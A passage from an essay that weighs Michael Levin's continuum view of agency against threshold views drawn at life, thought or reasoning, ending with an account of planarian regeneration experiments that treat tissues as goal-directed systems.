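Jaeger has no evidence that such a jump exists. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), the host said he would be the same person with a prosthetic hand or one artificial neuron, and probably with a thousand, and asked where the limit was. Jaeger brought up the paradox of the heap and the related puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. He accepted that someone with a few replaced neurons would stay the same person, at least for a while, that brains have a lot of redundancy, and that there is a huge grey zone. He was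 "pretty sure" that replacement would fail at some point if the devices couldn't improvise and maintain themselves as cells do, but he called the location of that point an empirical question and didn't claim that full replacement is impossible.

So Jaeger believes both in a difference in kind, based on how organisms build and maintain themselves, and in a wide border zone. The two beliefs are consistent, as the case of pregnancy shows. Levin can't refute this view by producing more hybrids, because Jaeger already expects some to be hard to classify.

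Levin replies to people who insist that living things are not machines by saying that whether to treat a body as a machine depends on the job, and he uses a surgeon and a psychotherapist as examples. Jaeger would answer that the limits he describes belong to organisms, not to anyone's choice of tools. They disagree about what a category is, and the example of a cyborg wouldn't settle that.

The percentages in the hybrid argument are also somewhat suspect. A 75-kilogram driver in a 1,500-kilogram car makes up about 5% of the combined weight, and nobody considers the driver a borderline agent. Levin would reply that the parts of his hybrids are far more tightly coupled than a driver and a car, and they are. But if coupling is what matters, the percentages are a poor guide, because a small change in percentage needn't be a small change in coupling.

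*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Levin co-wrote, treats the slime mould *Physarum* as half of a hybrid when an experimenter confines it to a maze or a network of channels. The mould spreads irregularly in the open, but in the network it settles on short, well-connected routes between its food sources. The paper's model gives each tube a transport cost proportional to *LQ*²/*D*, where *L* is the tube's length, *Q* the flow through it and *D* how easily it conducts. The cost rises with length, rises more steeply with flow, and falls when the mould reinforces the tube. Minimising the total cost, as currents do in an electrical network, yields the efficient routes. This solution comes from the mould and the walls together. The mould doesn't compute the total anywhere and the walls contain no information about the answer, so it would make little sense to ask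 what percentage of the solution is alive.

### Degrees of what?

Even if agency comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that all agents fit on one scale. For example, we could compare a dog with a chess computer that stores nothing between games by giving them rough, invented marks out of ten.

| | Memory | Planning | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Chess computer | 1 | 9 | 1 |

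The dog remembers people and places for years and copes with a new house or a new owner. The computer looks many moves ahead but can only play chess. If the three columns count equally, the dog wins by 17 to 11, but if planning counts three times as much as each of the others, the computer wins by 29 to 21. The correct weights depend on why we want the ranking, so we couldn't determine them by experimenting on dogs or computers.

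We can say that one system has more agency than another, without weighting the columns, if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. The dog ranks above a thermostat by this test, but neither the dog nor the chess computer ranks above the other. This kind of ordering is called a partial order, because only some pairs can be ranked. We can still list a sequence of systems in which each has more agency than the one before.

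Several recent accounts accordingly describe a system with a profile. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat the agency of AI systems as a spectrum but divide it into eight dimensions, each with ordered levels. A higher level means more of the quality, but not by any stated amount, so adding up levels across dimensions would produce a number without a clear meaning.

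Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that no single ladder of agency can characterise a system and proposes a more elaborate scheme, the "agency signature". Ferreira scores 21 elements, giving 1 to an element that has its own mechanism and helps to select behaviour, a half to one that is partial or implicit, and 0 to one that is absent. A system's coverage of a group of elements is its average score across that group. The scheme also works for whole research traditions, such as the belief-desire-intention approach, in which software commits itself to plans, and mixed-initiative interaction, in which a program works out when it is worth interrupting its user. Each of these two scores higher than the other in some respects, much as the dog and the chess computer do.

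| Group of elements | Belief-desire-intention | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that all agents share | 44% | 61% |
| Acting on its own goals | 83% | 0% |
| Acting under someone's authority | 10% | 0% |
| Lasting partnership with a person | 0% | 50% |

Ferreira estimated these figures from the literature rather than by measuring working systems, but they show that a single total would give little information.

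Describing a system with a profile doesn't imply that agency comes in degrees, though. Ferreira requires five elements, and a system that entirely lacks any one of them is not an agent: lasting intentions, perception of the situation, a weighing of what matters in it, choice within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A thermostat fails because it only compares a temperature with a setpoint and never weighs how much the difference matters. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations fails on the same element, since it judges each message by itself. If it gains a memory that affects what it later flags or defers, and weighs the consequences before it uses a tool, its score on that element rises from 0 to a half and it counts as a minimal agent.

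Ferreira says that agency is a matter of degree above the minimum. This is a threshold view, much like the function that stays at zero and then climbs. It also allows for borderline cases, where an element is close to the boundary between absent and partial. Ferreira asks the scorer to mark these cases as critical and, where useful, to give the alternative verdict. Part of the jump at the minimum also comes from the scoring scale of 0, a half and 1, which has no value for a slight trace of an element.

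Solé and colleagues treat cognition, rather than agency, as a graded capacity. Their map of systems without brains has axes for spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. Bacteria, slime moulds, organs and engineered living constructs form clusters on the map, with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues attribute these gaps to evolutionary accidents, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering, and say that the gaps don't mark impossible kinds of cognition.

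That fits a little awkwardly with Levin's claim that engineers can fill in the series between any two forms. The map can't settle this, because its makers placed the systems relative to one another without measuring distances, so the width of a gap depends partly on how they chose to draw it. They also acknowledge that the continuum view and its rival both depend on an earlier choice about which features count as cognitive.

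In the caption to his 2022 drawing of the spectrum, Levin writes that it is not a *scala naturae*, the old ranking of nature from the lowest things up to humans, and that evolution can move in any direction through the space of cognitive capacities. He wants experimenters to ask "what kind of" cognition a system has as well as how much.

This is a sensible position, but it makes the spectrum a partial order, in which some systems can't be ranked against each other. Clock, thermostat, dog and person are well-chosen examples that can be ranked, because each does at least as well as the one before on nearly anything we would want to count. The chess computer has no obvious place in that sequence, and we can't give a single answer to how much agency it has until we say which capacities matter and why.

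### What categories are for

Fridman argued that categories are useful in practice. If everything is a spectrum, he said, it becomes hard to make concrete statements. Biology and physics may fundamentally be the same thing, but the words are useful, and the two departments are noticeably different. He added that categories could help us estimate how many alien civilisations there are. We would want to know which innovations got life going on Earth and how likely they are elsewhere, and that is easier if we can identify them as distinct events.

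Levin agreed that categories are "absolutely useful" for glossing over things. Science depends on being able to say something without first saying everything. Categories cause problems when people forget what they left out. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that biologists who put cells and minds in different categories never try the methods of behavioural science on cells. He expects fixed criteria to hurt the search for life elsewhere in the same way, by making us poor at recognising unfamiliar forms of it.

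When critics tell Levin that he is making a category error, he points to the history of physics. A few hundred years ago, applying one set of laws to both falling objects on Earth and bodies in the sky would have seemed the same kind of error.

The comparison with Newton is fair up to a point. His unification succeeded because the calculations were right for the moon as well as the apple, and by Levin's own standard the extension of psychology to cells has to succeed in the same way, case by case. But then his objection applies to people who refuse to test it, and someone can firmly believe in a difference in kind and still run the test.

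He wants more categories, each for a specific capacity, so that people can say which problems a system solves and what sort of learning it can manage. He doesn't want to replace the categories with a remark that everything is intelligent because, as he told Fridman, a person who says so "can't do anything after that". Knowing only that a tissue is "somewhat intelligent" doesn't help a biologist decide how to work with it. If she also knows that it habituates but can't learn associations, she can expect that repeating a stimulus may change its response, and that training it the way Pavlov trained his dogs won't work.

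## Views that draw a line at life, thought or reasoning

None of Levin's arguments against sharp lines rules out a threshold view that allows a border zone. Defenders of such a view must still explain why the line belongs in a particular place, and why things below it have none of the property instead of a little. Biologists and philosophers have proposed three main places. One is life, because only a living thing has something to lose. Another is thought, if thinking requires inner states that can be wrong about the world. The highest is a kind of reasoning that perhaps only people can do.

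### Something to lose

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, define agency as the capability of a living system to start actions according to its own internal norms. They then try to explain how a piece of matter could come to have norms of its own, beginning with how a cell keeps itself going:

1. The cell's metabolism turns food into large molecules such as proteins.
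2. Those molecules fold and work properly only in a fluid of the right composition, which the cell has to maintain.
3. A membrane controls what enters and leaves, which keeps the fluid right. The cell builds the membrane and its pumps from the molecules in step 1.

If any of the three stops, the others soon stop too. Jaeger and colleagues call this *organisational closure*, meaning that every process in the system depends on another and helps to produce another. Such a system has to keep working to exist, so some events are good for it and others are bad, whether or not anyone observes it. It also has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.

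A thermostat's goal of 20 degrees comes from the person who turned the dial, and the thermostat is unharmed if the boiler breaks and the pipes freeze. Similarly, a clock is no worse off for being slow. Jaeger and colleagues don't count either as an agent, but they do count a bacterium, a dog and a human. They also exclude candle flames and hurricanes, which keep themselves going for a while but don't make their own parts and burn through their energy as fast as they can. An organism looks for more energy or stores some as fat.

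Jaeger and colleagues think that swimming towards sugar and away from toxins is enough to make a bacterium an agent, even though it does so by evolved habit, with no awareness and very little flexibility. They reserve cognition for agents that can have a wrong model of the world. A bacterium may swim up a sugar gradient and find no food at the top, but they think it is too simple to have had a wrong model of the pond.

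Jaeger and colleagues also accept a border zone, citing a computer model by Egbert and Barandiaran in which a minimal metabolism can be slowly dying but still alive for a limited time. A frozen embryo is a harder case for them. They say that an organism dies if it ceases to repair and replenish itself, but a frozen embryo manufactures nothing, sometimes for decades, and can still grow into a child. They could amend the account to cover anything that can resume making itself once conditions improve. The constant danger of falling apart would then matter less than they suggest, because a frozen embryo has no more urgent need to act than a switched-off machine does.

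The account also has to explain how the goal of staying alive leads to everything else that animals and people want. A chess player and a fasting monk both have goals that do nothing to keep them alive. Jaeger and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody fully understands how the basic norm of survival connects to other norms.

### Judging what matters

Jaeger and colleagues have a second argument, aimed at algorithms in particular. A chess program operates in what they call a small world, a term they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone has already defined what counts as a position, a move and a win. An animal lives in a large world, where a smell, a shadow or a gap in the hedge may or may not matter. Before the animal can solve any problem, it has to work out what is relevant to that problem.

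Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can judge relevance. It would have to search through possible ways of framing the problem, and that search would need a frame of its own, and so on without end. They conclude that algorithms can't fully capture what organisms are, since all organisms judge relevance.

The regress is real if every frame has to come from an earlier calculation, but the bacterium inherited its frame rather than calculating it. The frame came from countless generations of ancestors that happened to respond to the right chemicals. Levin asks why only mutation and selection should be able to make minds, when engineers can use the same trial and error and add rational design. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that selection could act on those ancestors only because they lived or died by how they responded. That is a fair answer, but it relies on self-maintenance, so the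 argument about relevance adds little of its own.

This view is also hard to test. Language models routinely turn vague requests into definite tasks, which looks much like framing a problem. But Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic judging relevance, so it is unclear what behaviour would count as evidence against their view.

The simpler argument, about whose goals a machine pursues, doesn't have this weakness. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, grants that a self-driving car has some autonomy, but holds that it always acts on behalf of the people who set its objectives. He leaves open the possibility of artificial agents in the future. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory, because he thinks a system's organisation is what matters.

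Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, draw a tighter line, limiting minimal agency to cells. They exclude viruses, which need a host cell to do anything, and ecosystems, which contain agents without being agents. An organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. An organism also depends on its particular materials, whereas a hammer can be made of wood or steel. They argue that a machine that appears to act is expressing its makers' agency, and they think machines are unlikely ever to have agency of their own.

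Requiring a parent is awkward because the first cell didn't have one. Levin imagines a shiny, metallic, personable visitor from another planet and asks whether we should judge it by its abilities, composition or origins. Jaeger could ask whether the visitor makes and maintains itself. Soto and Sonnenschein would apparently have to deny that it is an agent because it is metal or because somebody built its ancestors. Neither seems a good reason if the visitor meets all their other requirements for an agent.

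### Who benefits?

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon pressed Levin on the same subject in a 90-minute conversation on the podcast Mind Body Solution in April 2025. Deacon is one of several thinkers whose work contains versions of organisational closure, according to *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, a Brain Inspired interview with a current defender of the idea.

Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down* describes the conversation. Levin held that any system capable of error already has norms, and that purpose scales up gradually from simple adaptive behaviour. He pointed out that people can train even a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. Deacon asked who benefits, arguing that talk of better and worse outcomes is meaningful only if somebody or something benefits or suffers.

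A thermostat registers a gap between its reading and its setpoint, which is all that Levin's notion of error requires. But when the thermostat fails, the gap is bad only for the people in the house, who get cold, whereas a paramecium being trained can itself starve.

Deacon draws his line at something simpler than a cell. He thought bacteria were already too complex to explain where purpose began, so he worked out an idealised system in which self-maintaining chemistry could give rise to it. This makes him a gradualist about how purpose arose, though he thinks the process ended in something new.

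Levin replied in a comment under the *Footnotes2Plato* account. He thinks "it's all about the observer", who can easily notice agency in complex animals but has to work very hard to notice it in simple chemical reactions or sorting algorithms. This doesn't answer Deacon, because agency that is hard to notice can still be a property of the system, and one can still ask what makes it agency.

Three months later the two men's positions were still far apart. Footnotes2Plato's *A Biophilosophical Dialogue* (2025), written after a conference on the philosophy of biology, suggests a compromise based on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, in which some sort of aim runs through all of nature and living things cross a new threshold of autonomy. This would preserve both Levin's continuum and Deacon's line. But it would also attribute aims to energy itself, and it is hard to see what experiment could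 test that.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

Drawing the line at thought would put the bacterium on the same side as the thermostat. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", deliberately provoked people who wanted such a line. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) credits a simple thermostat with exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It also gives the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy wrote that the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He added that it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

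He considered it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He preferred whichever account used the fewest beliefs, so he ascribed none to stones. He also found it hard to ascribe any to cars, although cars are much more complex than thermostats.

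His own heating supplied an example. One day it was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither had made a mistake. Another controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve had stuck. This was a sensible way to look for a fault, and it didn't require him to know how any of the devices worked inside. (He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. But refusing to include the easy cases, McCarthy (1983) wrote, is like starting the number system with two.)

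In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against McCarthy that the study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is wrong. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he saw nothing in a piece of metal on the wall that could give its states any of these qualities. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he said that he admired McCarthy's courage and recalled asking him what his thermostat believed and getting the list of three in reply.

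Searle's main argument was that running a computer program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese following a book of rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. He thought running a program was only following rules of this kind. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he held that anything else that thinks must have causal powers equal to a brain's.

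One popular objection was that the whole system of person and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied by comparing the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. The man knows no Chinese, but the process may understand it if it meets certain other conditions.

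Even if the Chinese room argument is right, it doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which runs no program. Searle excluded thermostats by appealing to common sense, which McCarthy was questioning. Searle also didn't specify which causal powers of the brain are needed for mental states. He ascribed real mental states to animals as well as people, so dogs qualify, but his test gives no clear answer about a bacterium.

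McCarthy's case also has a gap, because his thermostat hardly passes his own test for legitimacy. If a woman believes that the room is too cold, she might light a fire, fetch a jumper, complain to the landlord or pretend to be comfortable. If a thermostat "believes" the same thing, we can expect only that it will send a signal to the furnace. The two descriptions share a little information. If that is all McCarthy meant, he has shown that a thermostat has something in common with a believer, and Searle could agree with that.

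### Can a body plan be wrong?

The philosopher Fred Adams has set out more exactly what a thermostat lacks. In *Cognition Wars* (2018), he charges people who find cognition in cells and plants with stretching words like "memory" and "decision" until they no longer mean what they did. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, summarise his requirements. Cognition in the full sense needs representations, and these must meet three conditions:

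- They are about something.
- They present it under a particular aspect. A woman can believe that the plumber is at the door without believing that her new neighbour is at the door, even if the plumber is her new neighbour.
- They can be wrong.

Humans pass the test, while a clock and a thermostat fail it, as does a bacterium on Adams's view. Whether a dog passes depends on whether it sees things under aspects, which is hard to find out.

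Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that basic versions of all this exist in the way bodies grow. Their main example is the planarian flatworm, which regrows lost parts. A stable electrical pattern in its tissues determines how many heads the cells will build after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern, so a worm with one head can carry a pattern for two. Chis-Ciure and Levin therefore say the pattern represents a body that the worm doesn't have. They add that the pattern is a sparse signal that the cells must interpret, and that growth can go wrong when tissue misperceives it.

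The pattern does seem to be about something, in the sense that it guides growth towards a particular result and growth stops when that result is reached. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 also stores a target that hasn't been reached yet. If storing such a target is enough for the worm's pattern to be about something, then the thermostat's setting is about something too. Levin wouldn't mind that conclusion, but Adams could fairly say that the condition no longer distinguishes thinking from what any system with a setpoint does.

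The two-headed pattern isn't wrong, either. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted a shopping list with the record a detective makes while following the shopper around. If both include eggs and the shopper buys none, only the record is mistaken. The worm's pattern is like the list. Chis-Ciure and Levin have a better case when they say that tissues misperceive signals, because perception, like the detective's record, is supposed to match what is there.

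Even then, it is hard to show that something has made a mistake rather than merely failed. Fred Dretske, in *Misrepresentation* (1986), discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere these pull them down towards magnetic north, away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. One could say that the bacteria were wrong about where the safe water was, or equally that their magnets correctly indicated the direction of an unusual field. Nothing about the bacteria obviously favours the first description, and a tissue that grows the wrong organ raises the same difficulty.

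The reply is weakest on aspects. Chis-Ciure and Levin stress that the link between an electrical pattern and an organ is arbitrary, like the link between a word and its meaning. But an arbitrary sign needn't present anything under an aspect. A red light means stop by convention, but it doesn't present stopping in one way rather than another. To meet Adams's condition, a tissue would need two representations of the same body that it used differently, as the woman does with "the plumber" and "my neighbour". Chis-Ciure and Levin don't describe such a case. Their reply makes some progress on the first condition and perhaps the third, but none on the second.

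### A dog at the wrong tree

Aspects also make it difficult to attribute thoughts to dogs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands barking at the oak. It seems natural to say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson asks what exactly a dog believes when we say it thinks a cat went up an oak tree. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person who believes something about a tree also believes many other things about trees, such as that they grow and need soil, and these other beliefs help to determine what the belief is. It is hard to find anything in the dog that could determine its belief in the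 same way.

This is only a preliminary. Davidson's main argument is about surprise:

1. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice the difference between what he believed and how things are. He needs the idea of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
2. Nobody can have beliefs without being capable of this kind of surprise, and so without having the idea of a belief.
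3. The idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what one happens to think comes from communicating with others about a shared world, and this takes language.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson put the dog below the line, with the bacterium, the thermostat and the clock. He thought that action required intention, so without thoughts the dog isn't an agent in his sense either. He didn't want people to stop explaining dogs by their beliefs, since people have no better method, but he compared this to watching a heat-seeking missile. An onlooker who doesn't know how the missile works may have no better explanation than that it wants to destroy the aeroplane, and the onlooker would still be wrong. Levin judges an attribution by how well it works, so his placing rule doesn't allow that conclusion.

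Davidson admitted that he couldn't prove the third step, and the second is also open to doubt. A dog that finds its bowl empty will look elsewhere. It has corrected an expectation, and it isn't obvious that it had to think *about* the expectation to do so. McCarthy distinguished beliefs from beliefs about beliefs for much the same reason. No English sentence captures exactly what the dog thinks about the oak, but that may show only that English is poorly suited to describing a dog's thoughts. An experimenter could move the cat's scent to another tree, or replace the tree with a post, and gradually find out which features the dog was tracking.

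Some animals also seem to keep track of how reliable their own memories are. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, often let them choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test always earned a less popular food. Both monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often when he hadn't shown them a picture.

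Great apes may anticipate the mistakes of others. In *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked apes' eyes as the apes watched films. In one film, a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks, and the costumed figure left while the man was away. When he returned, most of the apes that anticipated his search looked first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the figure.

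Davidson could accept both results and still deny that these animals have beliefs. A monkey might respond to a weak memory as it would to a faint smell, without any idea of being mistaken, and an ape might have learned that people search where they last saw a thing. But these replies make it harder to say where the line falls. If a creature can act on its own uncertainty and predict another's mistake, anyone who denies that it has beliefs should be able to say what more it would have to do, besides talk about it.

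### Relations between relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli have a more modest and more testable thesis. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), they accept that animals think, learn and form mental representations, but argue that Darwin was wrong to say that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Animals can pick up relations they perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another. Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can go beyond appearances to abstract relations in which things play roles, and reason about relations between those relations. They argue that this one difference appears in analogy, language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds.

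One test shows the subject a pair of matching shapes and then offers two other pairs, only one of which contains shapes that match each other. The subject has to choose the pair with the same relation between its shapes, even though it shares no shape with the first pair. Pigeons and baboons can pass a version that uses displays of many icons, but they do worse as the number of icons falls. Penn and colleagues infer that the animals respond to how varied a display looks, which requires no concept of sameness.

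Since then, crows have passed the version with pairs. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), trained two hooded crows to match cards that were identical in colour, shape or number. The crows then chose correctly well above chance on pairs that could be matched only by relation, without any training on that task. A determined critic can reply that the crows may have matched how varied the pairs looked, since even two shapes look more varied if they differ. Earlier work had found that chimpanzees could also pass with pairs if they had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". So part of the gap between humans and other animals may come from the symbols that people give their children, although chimpanzees have to get their tokens from people too.

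These results weaken the claim that no animal can handle relations between relations. But matching two pairs of shapes is still very different from explaining tides by the moon. Whether this is a difference of kind depends on whether the ability used to match the shapes would, with more memory and better symbols, be enough to explain the tides. Experiments on crows alone cannot show that.

### What is left below the line

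The verdicts differ partly because the lines concern different properties.

| View | What the line marks | Clock | Thermostat | Bacterium | Dog | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | Agency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soto and Sonnenschein | Agency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle | Real mental states | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Adams | Cognition | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
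| Davidson | Belief, and so action | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penn and colleagues | Reasoning about abstract relations | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A bacterium could have goals of its own, as Jaeger says, but no beliefs, as Davidson says. They seem to disagree about whether it is an agent because only Davidson reserves the word for creatures that act on reasons. Most of these lines could therefore coexist on Levin's spectrum, each marking where a new capacity begins. That would suit Levin fairly well, since he wants more categories for particular capacities.

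Each of these lines is compatible with degrees above it. Jaeger and colleagues describe a "gradual continuity" between a bacterium avoiding toxins and a person weighing up options. On Searle's account, beliefs can be stronger or weaker, and a creature that meets Adams's conditions could have many ways of representing a thing or only a few. Davidson thought that a child acquires beliefs in a growing network. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he regretted that we have no good vocabulary for what lies between a mindless creature and a thinking one. For Penn and colleagues, people could differ in how many relations they can hold in mind at once, just as animals differ in the relations they can perceive.

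People who hold these views can still accept that a dog is more capable than a worm, or an adult than a toddler. For agency, the remaining dispute is whether things like thermostats have very small goals of their own or merely serve their owners' goals. Levin's placing rule can't settle this, because both sides can agree that talking about goals helps people use a thermostat.

But Deacon's question about the beneficiary might have practical consequences. Rewarding a dog works because sausage is good for the dog, or at least because the dog wants it, and one can't offer a thermostat anything. If training worked only on systems with something to gain, the line at life would fall exactly where Levin's spectrum passes from resetting goals to reward and punishment. But programmers already train software with a number they call a reward. Jaeger and colleagues say that the word is a metaphor here,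 because the target comes from outside. They may be right, but the training still works. The line at life may therefore mark a real difference in whether anything matters to a system, without determining which methods will change its behavior.

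## Experiments that treat cells, gene networks and programs as agents

Levin's rule for placing a system on the spectrum is to try different methods on it rather than debate what it is. His model case is pigeon training, which gets a result that nobody knows how to get by rewiring the bird. His group has looked for similar results in less likely places, including regenerating worms, networks of genes and short computer programs. These experiments support the spectrum only if a method from further along it gave control that a mechanical approach hadn't already given, though several are interesting either way.

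### Worms that regrow two heads

If you cut the head and tail off a planarian flatworm, the remaining trunk grows a new head at one end and a new tail at the other, then stops growing. Levin interprets this as a feedback loop whose setpoint is the worm's body plan. If he is right, an experimenter should be able to change the stored plan and let the cells carry it out, just as someone can turn up a thermostat and let the boiler heat the house.

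Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, tried this on 593 trunk fragments. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells share current through channels called gap junctions, so the voltages form a pattern across the whole body. The experimenters soaked the fragments for the first three days in octanol, a chemical that closes the junctions, and then moved them to plain water, where octanol washes out of the tissue within a day. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of the worms had a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The other 3% or so had no eyes and an odd shape.

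When the experimenters cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They repeated the cutting for months, with the same result, until the worms were too small to cut.

The treatment had also changed the worms that looked normal, though not visibly. When Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, as late as eight weeks after the first cut, 23% of 155 grew two heads. Each cut seems to give a treated worm roughly a one-in-four chance of growing two heads, and none of the two-headed worms reverted on their own. If the odds stay the same, the share of a treated group that still has one head after *n* rounds of regrowth is about 0.75ⁿ, which is 56% after two rounds and 32% after four.

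The normal-looking worms that went on to grow two heads had no hidden head tissue in their tails. The one tail gene that Durant and colleagues checked was as active as usual, and the dividing stem cells were in the usual places. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tail was depolarised, meaning that the voltage across its cell membranes was smaller than usual. In an ordinary worm, the head end is more depolarised than the tail.

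Durant and colleagues then tried to reverse the change. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that blocks an ion pump and shifts the voltages in the opposite direction. Of these, 34% regrew as ordinary one-headed worms and remained so through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all 102 untreated controls kept growing two heads. In *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (2019), Durant, Bischof and colleagues later found that depolarising the wound during the first three hours was enough to produce two heads, although the anatomy takes about ten days to form.

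A mechanical approach had already given researchers control over the number of heads a worm grows. The 2019 paper notes that silencing either of two genes, β-catenin or wnt1, also makes heads grow where tails should be, and silencing other genes in the same pathway produces worms with two tails. Silencing three of the genes that build gap junctions has the same effect as octanol. The brief octanol treatment added evidence that worms keep the new plan after the treatment ends. Gene silencing can't show this, as Durant and colleagues point out, because an experimenter can't withdraw the injected molecules that silence the gene.

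This result fits the thermostat's place on the spectrum fairly well. The experimenters had to know about gap junctions and ion pumps, but not how to build a head. Their control was poor, though, because the intervention worked one time in four and had only two settings. Durant and colleagues call the system a bistable switch, meaning one with two stable positions, and a light switch also stays where it was last set. Unlike a light switch, the worm's cells rebuild whatever is missing and stop when the body is complete. Biologists already knew this, but the experiment adds that the target of this correction can change without any change to the genes.

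It is less certain that the worm stores the target in the voltage pattern. The dye shows only the outermost few layers of cells, to a depth of about a twentieth of a millimetre. Drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can also produce two-headed worms, according to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review. The voltage could be one of several things an experimenter can change to push the system into its other state.

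In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin compares the two-headed worms to animals in which neuroscientists have planted false memories, and describes a circuit that an experimenter can set to read "2". The comparison captures the memory's persistence but makes it sound richer than the evidence shows, since experimenters have written only two settings into it here. Levin's other example suggests that tissue can store more. Deer farmers have long known that if a stag injures an antler, an extra branch can grow at the same spot in later years, even though the old antlers have fallen off. That would be a memory for a location, although it has only been observed and does not yet provide a way to control the deer.

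### Heads that tolerate barium

Barium chloride blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, put flatworms in a barium solution, and the worms' heads quickly degenerated. Kept in fresh barium, the worms grew new heads that barium didn't harm.

Levin's group describes this as problem-solving. A worm has tens of thousands of genes, and changing the activity of most of them would not help it survive barium, yet its cells arrive at changes that work. Chis-Ciure and Levin later used the barium worms to calculate how much better the cells do than blind search.

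The experiment also gave people control over the worms, but by the most mechanical method, finding the part that matters and changing it, as an engineer repairs a machine. Emmons-Bell and colleagues compared gene activity in adapted and ordinary heads, inferred that barium was overexciting the cells, and tested the idea with drugs. Blocking chloride and calcium channels let heads survive their first exposure to barium, and blocking another family of channels, TRPM, reversed the adaptation. A method closer to training would be to raise the barium dose slowly and see whether the worms learn to tolerate it with their original heads intact.

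A newer study makes it harder to judge whether "search" is the right description. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, point out that the 2019 study measured gene activity in pooled worms, which hides differences between individuals, and didn't separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. They therefore kept worms in separate dishes and measured each one. They compared 12 worms that had regrown heads in barium with six intact worms in plain water and six that had recently regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

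| Compared with intact worms | Genes with different activity, of about 39,700 |
|---|---|
| Regrown from a tail piece in plain water | 1,853 |
| Regrown head in barium | 132 |
| On both lists | 42 |

That leaves 90 genes whose activity changed in barium but not in ordinary regrowth. The small number is impressive if the cells had to find those genes among nearly 40,000, but it isn't clear that they searched. Ten of the 12 worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two formed a second group, which Kapsetaki and colleagues consider suggestive rather than conclusive because it is so small. They say the data don't fit the idea that each worm found its own solution. Living with 29 other worms made almost no difference.

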